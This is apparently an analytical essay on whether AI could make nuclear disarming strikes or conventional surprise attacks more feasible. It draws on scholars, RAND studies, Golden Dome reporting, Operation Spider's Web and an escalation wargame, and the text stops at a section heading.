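Submarines are the hardest part of a disarming strike because missing one can be ruinous for the attacker. A single Russian submarine can carry 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

In some conditions, satellite radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lasers of certain frequencies can reach submarines at depths of up to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Sensors on the seabed could monitor narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and underwater drones could then follow a submarine that passed through. AI would help pick a faint signal out of ocean noise and steer the drones. An American navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, tried to train software to track submarines better than people do.

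Horowitz also doubts that underwater drones could reliably find missile submarines. The drones are small and short of power, and they can't easily send what they find through seawater. Covering even the known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. But Lieber and Press note that in parts of the Cold War, the American navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Those submarines were few and noisy, but Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed they were.

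### Command links

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. AI systems are now good at finding flaws in software, which could allow an attack on the command network itself. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't take over a warning system outright, but expects that one could confuse it, delay it or make officers doubt what it shows.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon recommends disconnecting command systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. He also points out that disabling communications works only for a time, so the attacker must still destroy the weapons before the links come back. Even a ten-minute delay could keep missiles in their silos, but it would matter much less to a submarine captain, who can wait days for an order.

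### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose Estmark has 100 mobile launchers, and Norland destroys each one independently with probability r. On average, 100 × (1 − r) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is r¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher, r | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
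| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

The last column is q in the break-even formula for a disarming strike. An r of 0.999 is difficult to reach because Norland must find each launcher, keep track of it, deliver a working weapon and hit it. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, r is only 0.996 and the chance that no launcher survives is 67 per cent.

The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but the same satellites and software would guide them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Norland's image-recognition software works as intended, which makes r 0.999, and a 10 per cent chance that Estmark has camouflage new to the software, which cuts r to 0.909. The average is still 0.99, but the chance that no launcher survives rises from 37 per cent to about 81 per cent, because shared errors make failures happen together. If the camouflage works, though, about nine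 launchers survive, and destroying all of them is practically impossible. Buying better missiles also can't raise Norland's overall chance of destroying every launcher above 90 per cent, because they would rely on the same software.

### Why nobody can test the figures

To be 95 per cent confident that its system misses fewer than one launcher in a thousand, Norland would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. It could run some of these in peacetime by tracking Estmark's launchers for months before an attack and checking the results against other intelligence. A good record would be some evidence that the system works. But Estmark has strong reason to save its best decoys and hiding places for a war, and software trained on peacetime behaviour could fail when that behaviour changes.

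No one can rehearse an entire disarming strike. Fearon stresses that it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, carried out once, against an enemy trying to spoil them. He can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. Simulations can't reliably estimate it either, because their results depend on what their designers assumed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes a similar point about defence, that no existing model captures how an entire nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis.

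An attacker therefore has reason to doubt both that the strike will succeed and that its estimate of the odds is right. It may calculate a 90 per cent chance of success but have no good way of telling whether the true figure is 90 or 40. A cautious leader would treat the second doubt as a reason to wait, though Van Evera's history of false optimism before wars suggests that some leaders would not be so cautious.

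### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Norland doesn't have to destroy every launcher if it can shoot down the missiles fired by those that survive. With r at 0.95, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers but a 99 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten, so a defence that could reliably stop ten missiles would make the strike very likely to work. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is what would make the scheme viable.

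The United States has no such defence. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles and gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each of ten missiles would stop all ten about two times in three, if misses were independent and every missile carried one warhead and no decoys. If five warheads arrived among 39 decoys that looked the same, the defenders could fire only one interceptor at each object, and their chance of stopping all five warheads would be about 5 per cent.

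Decoys work because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space, where they travel for 30 to 45 minutes. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* says that the current American system has never shown it can tell them apart, and that its few tests followed scripts that made success likely. AI might help, but it would need to be trained on decoys that the enemy keeps secret.

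The alternative is to hit a missile while its engine is still burning and before it releases anything. With modern missiles that leaves less than three minutes, so the interceptors must already be in orbit nearby. At any moment, most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defender needs a great many of them, and Pimpale imagines about 100,000.

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include such interceptors. His order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The programme's current aims are narrower. In September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, said that a first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against a decapitation strike or an attack by a "rogue nation". The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026)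 reports that a second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack makes American retaliation more certain, which gives Russia and China less reason to strike and does little to help an American first strike. Interceptors that cover the whole country, however, would also work against Russian or Chinese retaliation after an American first strike, as Kent and Thaler found. Russian and Chinese planners can't be sure which kind of defence they will face in 2035.

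Missiles that survive a first strike on Russia or China may not face much of a defence from Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, including more than $700 billion for space interceptors. In August Guetlein said that all twelve companies competing to build the interceptors had passed a first round of ground tests. By early December the Pentagon had cut several of them from parts of the competition for weak results, according to a Bloomberg report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. SpaceX, for example, was cut from the work on software to control the satellites. Lockheed Martin and Anduril are among the companies still competing, and flight tests should begin in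 2027.

Money is a more immediate problem. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate's Republican leader said in September that it was unlikely to pass. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reported that Guetlein had warned the effort would probably end without extra funding. He has also said he won't go ahead with space interceptors if they cost too much. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt that the country needs them.

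### Could AI make the attack affordable?

Pimpale would reply that these prices come from a world in which engineers do the work. In June 2026 he set out a shorter version of his case for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank where he is a fellow. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what an attacker must do:

- stop the victim from launching on warning
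- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept whatever survives
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

He argues that cost, rather than any law of physics, has protected nuclear forces so far. If AI automates most design and engineering by the mid-2030s, the leading country could afford far larger satellite networks and many more interceptors than any country can now. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

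Pimpale's main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. The defender would have it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one in the same article. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a decoy would still be cheaper than either.

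Pimpale's evidence on costs supports an even smaller change. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. He thinks this is possible because some production spending goes on office work and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

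Another difficulty is the time needed to prepare the attack. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build what the attack requires, but he puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would have comparable AI long before the satellites were up. His scenario needs a much larger lead, which he thinks could open up if AI speeds its own development and governments guard the results.

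A defender may also be too slow to fix a weakness that AI finds in its nuclear forces. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. The paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats all of them, but notes that this could start an arms race.

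### Deception and complexity

Sceptics think AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues this in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). His technical argument, as Fearon summarises it, concerns sensor fusion, which means combining readings from different sensors to work out what is where. With ten trucks and two sensors, there are 3.6 million ways to match one sensor's sightings to the other's. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. Geist argues that matching sightings at the scale of a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, including a quantum one.

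Computers can easily match sightings from two sensors, even when there are millions of possible combinations. With three or more sensors, no known method finds the best match quickly in every case, but good approximations often exist. An approximation that gets 99 per cent of matches right would satisfy almost any military user, but in a strike on 100 launchers it would leave one survivor on average.

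Decoys make a disarming strike harder. If Estmark builds nine convincing dummies for each of its 100 launchers, Norland faces 1,000 targets. Norland would need 2,000 warheads to aim two at each target, which is 450 more than the last American-Russian arms treaty allowed either country to deploy. Norland could use AI to tell real launchers from dummies, but Estmark could use AI to find the differences first and remove them. Estmark has the easier job because only a few of its launchers need to survive.

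Fearon argues more broadly that nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a much stronger one. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, and nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. AI could undo this only by making possible a nearly perfect disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, because states respond to every method of attack with countermeasures. Missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's navy. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

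Fearon accepts that restoring the ability to retaliate could bring new dangers, and some of his other countermeasures would be alarming. A state that feared a perfect missile shield might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the enemy's country and leave them there. That could restore deterrence, but if one were discovered, it might start the war they were meant to prevent.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also doubt that AI will end it. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they say the question matters because states have found it hard to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals. If AI removed that obstacle for one country, that country could threaten and dominate the others.

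For the largest arsenals, the sceptics have the stronger case. Pimpale's argument depends on progress against submarines, mobile launchers and surviving missiles all at once, while Russia or China needs only one of these to remain effective. Small arsenals are more vulnerable. Lieber and Press expect strong countries to be able to protect their forces and weaker ones to struggle. A country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines on patrol offers far fewer targets. If each launcher has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is 74 per cent for 30 launchers, compared with 37 per cent for 100.

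### Fear of a disarming strike

Estmark's government doesn't know r either, but has to decide how many launchers to build. Suppose it wants 20 to survive an attack. If it thinks Norland could destroy half its force, it needs 40 launchers. If it thinks Norland could destroy 95 per cent, it needs 400, and at 99 per cent it needs 2,000. If the true figure is 50 per cent and Estmark builds for one of the higher estimates, it will have ten or fifty times as many launchers as it needs for retaliation, and Norland might conclude that it is planning a first strike.

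Karl Mueller argues in the same 2025 collection as Fearon that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology. A state could attack to stop a rival from gaining a disarming capability, even if that capability would never have worked. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, even if AI somewhat improves its odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which both sides know the odds have shifted and each fears that the other will strike first.

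Building more weapons is slow, so a frightened government may change how it operates the ones it has. It can send its launchers out of their garrisons and more of its submarines to sea. This makes them much safer from attack, but a government preparing to strike first would do the same. Pimpale expects such fears to make states allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, years before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors.

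Horowitz argues that the effect of AI depends on how confident states already are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its submarines to survive gains little by handing warning or launch decisions to software that might fail, but one that fears for its forces may accept that risk to act faster. He thinks this helps explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in nuclear command, while Russia has explored uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States to take the risk.

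If he is right, better AI surveillance in one country could lead to riskier uses of AI in another. Horowitz is cautious about how much anyone can know, since militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous, partly because leaders may put too much trust in AI surveillance and take risks in a crisis.

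### Arsenals after New START

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 of those were deployed. Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of the total.

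China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year before, Startmag reports. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north and is finishing 30 more silos in the east. By about 2030, it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has stockpiled now, according to SIPRI figures in Defence Industry Europe.

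Even if each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker that aimed two at each of 300 silos would use 600 warheads and still leave three missiles on average. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would therefore have reason to build silos, as China has, but so would one that wanted more freedom to threaten others.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists its main limits for each country:

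- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

Each side could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Those visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming properly, so both governments were relying on their own intelligence well before the treaty ended. Russia offered to keep the main limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join.

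Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three powers now want to close what they see as gaps in their ability to deter, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. New limits on warheads alone might not reassure them. Lieber and Press argue that cutting warheads while sensors, interceptors and conventional missiles improve leaves an attacker with fewer targets and better means of hitting them. Pimpale suggests a treaty that would cap satellite networks, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He sees little chance of one, because the country leading in AI would give up an advantage and get nothing comparable in return.

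## Do AI-enabled conventional weapons reward the first blow?

A conventional first strike can be worth making even if it is far from perfect. A drone attack that destroys a third of an enemy's aircraft can change the course of a war, whereas a disarming strike that misses one nuclear submarine may end in catastrophe. Whether AI makes conventional first strikes more tempting depends on whether it favours the offence, making territory easier to take than to hold, and whether it favours the first mover, letting a force achieve much more by striking before the enemy does. Jervis separated these two questions in his 1978 article on the security dilemma.

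Suppose Norland and Estmark share a land border, and both have tanks that can break through any defensive line. If Norland attacks in the north on Monday, Estmark's tanks are still intact and can break through in the south on Tuesday. Attacking is easy, but going first gains little. Now suppose the strait separates them again, and each country has 200 aircraft parked in the open. Whoever strikes first destroys most of the other's air force, although neither army can cross the water. The tanks are the greater danger if one government wants the other's land, but the parked aircraft are if both governments want peace and fear each other.

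*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of "offence-defence balance", including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. A government may therefore learn nothing about when to strike from a claim that AI favours the offence.

### What raises and lowers the gain from surprise

Early losses can weaken a force disproportionately. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition dating from the First World War, a force's fighting strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. Suppose Norland and Estmark each have 1,000 equally good aircraft, and Norland destroys 300 of Estmark's on the ground. Estmark keeps 70 per cent of its aircraft but only 49 per cent of its strength. If the two air forces then fight to the finish, Norland still has about 714 aircraft when Estmark has none.

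Cheap drones let an attacker hit many places at once without risking pilots. Target-finding software can supply a fresh list of targets just before the attack, as Maven did in Iran. Coordination helps an attacker overwhelm defences. An air base that can shoot down 40 drones before reloading can stop 100 that arrive in groups of 20 if it has time to reload between groups, but if all 100 arrive together, 60 get through.

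The defender can reduce these gains by spreading its forces out. Suppose Norland keeps 60 bombers at three bases, and Estmark needs to smuggle one truckload of drones to each. If each truck has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that all of them arrive unnoticed is about 86 per cent. If Norland moves the bombers to thirty airfields, Estmark needs thirty trucks, and that chance falls to about 21 per cent. One captured truck could alert every base. A convincing dummy beside each bomber would also waste about half the drones that got through.

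Shelters and other passive defences protect a force without shooting at anything. According to research reported by RAND (2025), they can help deter an enemy by convincing it that its preferred attack is too risky and unlikely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. Large numbers of cheap weapons can have the same effect, because an enemy gains little by destroying a few of them.

### Operation Spider's Web

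The clearest test of drones against parked aircraft came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spider's Web. It was not a first strike, because the two countries had been at war for more than three years, but it depended on complete surprise. Kateryna Bondar describes the preparations in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) reportedly began planning more than 18 months ahead. It smuggled some 150 small drones, each costing between $600 and $1,000, into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. The Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases. Operators then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, so close to the bases that Russian air defences had no time to react.

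The drones attacked four bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A fifth base escaped attack because the munitions meant for it exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Janes, a defence intelligence company, matched videos of the attack to satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes* reports that American officials estimated the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026) gives Russia's own figure as 11 losses. The estimates of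 aircraft destroyed are therefore close, and most of the disagreement is about damage.

Even the lower figures are a serious loss, because Russia no longer makes either type of bomber. But the attack barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* estimates that Russia has 60 to 70 strategic bombers, about 10 per cent of its deployed strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. Russia lost seven Tu-95MS aircraft, about a tenth of those bombers and 1 per cent of the combined total.

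AI played at most a supporting role. Operators flew the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks, while open-source autopilot software kept them steady. The SBU says some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated automatically at the target. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) could not confirm this, and simpler software can also follow a planned route. Ukrainian planners reportedly used retired bombers in a museum to train software to recognise weak points such as fuel tanks. Bondar thinks this software probably helped the operators aim, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

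Finding the bombers was easy too. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that a person on a hill with binoculars could have confirmed that the bombers were there. The operation is strong combat evidence that cheap drones and good planning can destroy exposed aircraft, but weak evidence about what AI adds.

Other countries have the same weakness. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) warns NATO about expensive equipment left in the open at a few sites that anyone can find in satellite images. Air bases in the Pacific face a similar threat from missiles. Russia may spread its bombers over more airfields, but TWZ expects this would severely limit their use against Ukraine. Dispersal protects aircraft but makes them harder to arm, repair and send out together.

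The videos also show how easily an attacker can waste weapons. Drones landed on two A-50 radar planes, among the rarest aircraft in the Russian air force, but both may have been out of service, and at least one was missing engines. Russia may have protected working aircraft by leaving old ones outside.

### Why Russia held back

Putin told Trump on 4 June that Russia would retaliate. Two days later, Russia fired 452 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, killing at least four civilians, according to Kyiv Independent's *US believes Russia has not fully responded to Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. The Russian defence ministry called this a response to "terrorist acts". Pro-war Russian bloggers ridiculed that claim and called the strikes routine, according to Meduza's *Not yet payback* (2025). Ukraine said it had struck Russian missile sites just beforehand to weaken the attack, according to Vakulina's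 *Russian ‘retaliatory’ attack could have been worse* (2025). Russia was still describing its conventional barrages as responses in June 2026, when one killed at least 11 people, according to Reuters' *Russia says its overnight Ukraine strike was a response* (2026).

If the bloggers were right, Ukraine would have suffered most of the bombardment that followed its surprise attack even if it had not attacked. A government at peace would risk more by striking first, because its own attack would start the bombardment.

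Russia's nuclear threats failed to prevent the attack. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Podvig argues that the operation could not justify nuclear retaliation under Russian doctrine. One of the doctrine's conditions covers massed aircraft and drones, but only if they cross the Russian border, and these drones took off inside Russia. Another condition, which covers attacks that disrupt Russia's nuclear response, fits better, but Russia lost only about 1 per cent of its missiles and bombers, so its ability to respond remained almost intact.

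Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that drone attacks on Russia's nuclear bombers will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's doctrine is aimed at the United States. One case can't establish a rule, and the reasoning offers little reassurance about a war between great powers. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, but if American drones destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders would have to consider whether a disarming strike was under way. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* said at the time that Russia might make nuclear threats if it saw Western involvement.

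Russian leaders would probably have cared little whether software or a pilot had guided the drones. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, finds that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use. The choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter more.

### RAND's four competitions

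In January 2026, seven RAND researchers published a broader forecast, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). They divided warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They used simple models, past battles and known limits on computing to examine how AI would change each one, and they call their assessment preliminary. They studied who would gain an advantage, not who should shoot first, but each contest affects what a first blow could achieve.

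The researchers expect quantity to gain a significant edge over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the example of Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The researchers treat that as roughly the largest advantage a side could expect against an equal opponent. Under the square law, which multiplies the lethality of each weapon by the square of the number of weapons, three times as many Mustangs would cancel it out. Similarly, 950 simple drones would beat 300 jets that are each nine times as lethal, since 950² is 902,500 and 9 × 300² is 810,000.

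Extra aircraft used to cost more than they were worth. The researchers estimate that a Chinese J-20, a modern fighter with a pilot, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones together would cost a third less than the jets. An air force could also store drones for years, as it does missiles, because it would not need to fly them to keep pilots trained.

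These savings could make a first strike less rewarding, but only if the drones survive it. If a surprise attack destroyed just 60 of the 950 on the ground, the remaining 890 would lose to the jets. A country that replaced 300 fighters with 950 drones and parked them at the same few bases would still give its enemy a strong reason to strike first. The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the battle and fire at any opponent, so numbers might count for less in a war over long distances.

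The researchers expect AI to improve both hiding and finding, with neither gaining a permanent advantage. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move forces while satellites are out of view. It could also let some real units be seen to make the false picture more convincing. This extends an argument about nuclear launchers by Geist, who co-wrote the study, to conventional armies. An attacker that can't tell real targets from false ones gains less from a surprise attack. But an attacker could also use the same deception to hide its preparations, which would make surprise easier.

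The researchers favour mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units choose how to reach them. They doubt that AI will lead armies to put one all-knowing headquarters in charge or to let every unit decide for itself. Front-line units and headquarters will continue to know different things, however good their software is. An attacker gains less by destroying a headquarters if local units can carry on after losing contact with it.

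In cyber warfare, attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. According to findings reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, AI could reduce that advantage in the long term by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, but attackers will always keep some ability to get in. The defensive software can also become a target. RAND's European branch warns in *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability. An army that depends heavily on such systems gives its enemy a reason to disable them at the start of a war.

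The study also advises the United States not to count on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage". The phrase refers to a head start in the technology, which is different from an advantage in striking first. A country could be years ahead in AI and still gain nothing from a surprise attack if its rival's forces were well hidden.

The war in Ukraine partly supports the finding on quantity, since both sides use huge numbers of cheap drones. The other findings are mainly projections. No army has yet fought with software that runs an entire deception campaign, and no one knows how quickly AI will make military networks safer.

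### Drone swarms

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes a swarm from a large number of drones. Drones in a swarm share information and adjust to one another without waiting for orders. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled and do not really cooperate. The 117 drones of Spider's Web fit that description, since human operators coordinated the attack.

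Scharre expects drone swarms to change warfare over several decades. Armies divide soldiers into small units largely because one commander can't direct thousands of people at once. Software might direct thousands of drones, coordinate their attacks from many directions and repair a communications network as the enemy destroys parts of it. A swarm could therefore make an opening attack harder to stop. A swarm could also be harder to destroy in an opening attack, because the surviving drones would reorganise and continue.

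Some governments are working towards this. American officials told the *New York Times* that China is developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human intervention, according to Antena 3's *Noua cursă a înarmării pentru controlul AI*. The reported systems are still in development, and dozens of drones are far fewer than the thousands Scharre has in mind.

Scharre's (2026) argument about present weapons has more combat evidence behind it. He describes the war with Iran as America's first experience of an era in which cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups threaten a much stronger military. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap drones could also help the United States deter or defeat a rival with bigger forces. Both effects make a quick victory less likely for the stronger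 side, whoever strikes first.

### Can better information keep the peace?

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks there is a lot of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she argues that AI is not a single weapon and won't have a single effect. Faster and more autonomous weapons can make a threat of punishment more believable. They can also make it harder to reassure an enemy that it will be safe if it backs down, because the enemy may doubt that anyone can call the weapons off. Better intelligence can prevent misjudgements, provided the software and its data are reliable.

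Lonergan also points out that states find it hard to demonstrate AI weapons, partly because they want to keep them secret. Ukraine had the same problem as Japan in 1904, since it could not have threatened Russia with the drones in its trucks without losing them. Lonergan reasons from deterrence theory and offers the conclusions as propositions for others to test.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more optimistic. In it, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias argue that rivals find restraint harder when they know little about each other's strength and resolve. If AI reduces that uncertainty, it should support deterrence. They complain that warnings about AI and escalation had rested on literature reviews and illustrative scenarios, so they ran an experiment in early 2023.

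The researchers recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to play a country called Green. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was in a dispute with Green's ally, and both Green and Purple could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Only one of the two groups of players knew how advanced Purple's military AI was. The players didn't know that the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate no matter what Green did. Purple began with a crisis, then made limited strikes on the ally, and finally attacked Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons.

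The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in their strategy or the force of their response in the opening crisis, or in how they rated the nuclear risk of their later military responses. But after Purple's final attack, players who knew about Purple's AI generally chose limited strikes, while those who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional response. Some players in the second group hoped that hitting harder would end the fighting. The second group also preferred to target the weapons Purple could use to retaliate, although the difference in targeting was not statistically significant.

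The experiment is too small to show that AI makes no difference. With about fifteen people in each group, a standard test would usually miss a real difference as large as 30 versus 60 per cent. The players also had no AI to advise them, so the game tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not whether AI provides better information. Since Purple followed a script, the game could not show whether better information would have stopped it from attacking.

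Better information about a rival's forces can also help a state destroy them. If Norland uses software to analyze images of Estmark's bombers and finds that they are still unarmed, it may relax. But if Norland wants a war, it can use the same images to locate the bombers and strike before they are armed.

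## Can faster warning and automated decisions start a war by mistake?

A government can start a nuclear war that nobody wants if it believes a false report of an attack. Schelling pointed out that a frightened government tells its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes such mistakes more likely. Software can now do more of the judging of that evidence, and faster than officers can check it. The danger is greatest for governments that plan to launch on warning, because they have to decide before any warhead has landed.

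### From the satellite to the silo

The table follows Blair's timeline for the American response to a Russian missile attack, given in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The last column adds places where AI could help or go wrong, whether or not the United States uses it there.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust | Telling a launch from sunlight or a fire |
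| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Combining readings and estimating confidence |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and call advisers | Summarising the evidence |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | Ranking options and predicting casualties |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the likely targets | Matching radar tracks to satellite data |
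| 10–17 | The president hears updates and decides | Recommending a response |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon sends it in code | Preparing and checking the message |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the missiles in silos | Checking codes |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Assessing the damage |

On this timeline, the president has up to seven minutes to decide, but spends some of that listening to updates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American arms control group, estimates that this leaves two to three minutes at best for weighing options. Nobody else can make the decision. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, described his own job as giving advice (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to Blair, other senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do only listen unless the president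 asks for their views.

The main reason to launch quickly is to save the missiles in silos. American submarines would not start firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads had landed. A president who waited would lose many land-based missiles but could still retaliate from the sea. But Pimpale estimates that warheads from enemy submarines near the coast could land before the president's first briefing ended.

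AI could ease some of this pressure. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think. Saving two minutes at the start would nearly double the time that the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates the president would have. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, recommends tougher new sensors and better tools for presenting information to a president. It considers an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case. People in this chain also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

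### Who plans to launch on warning

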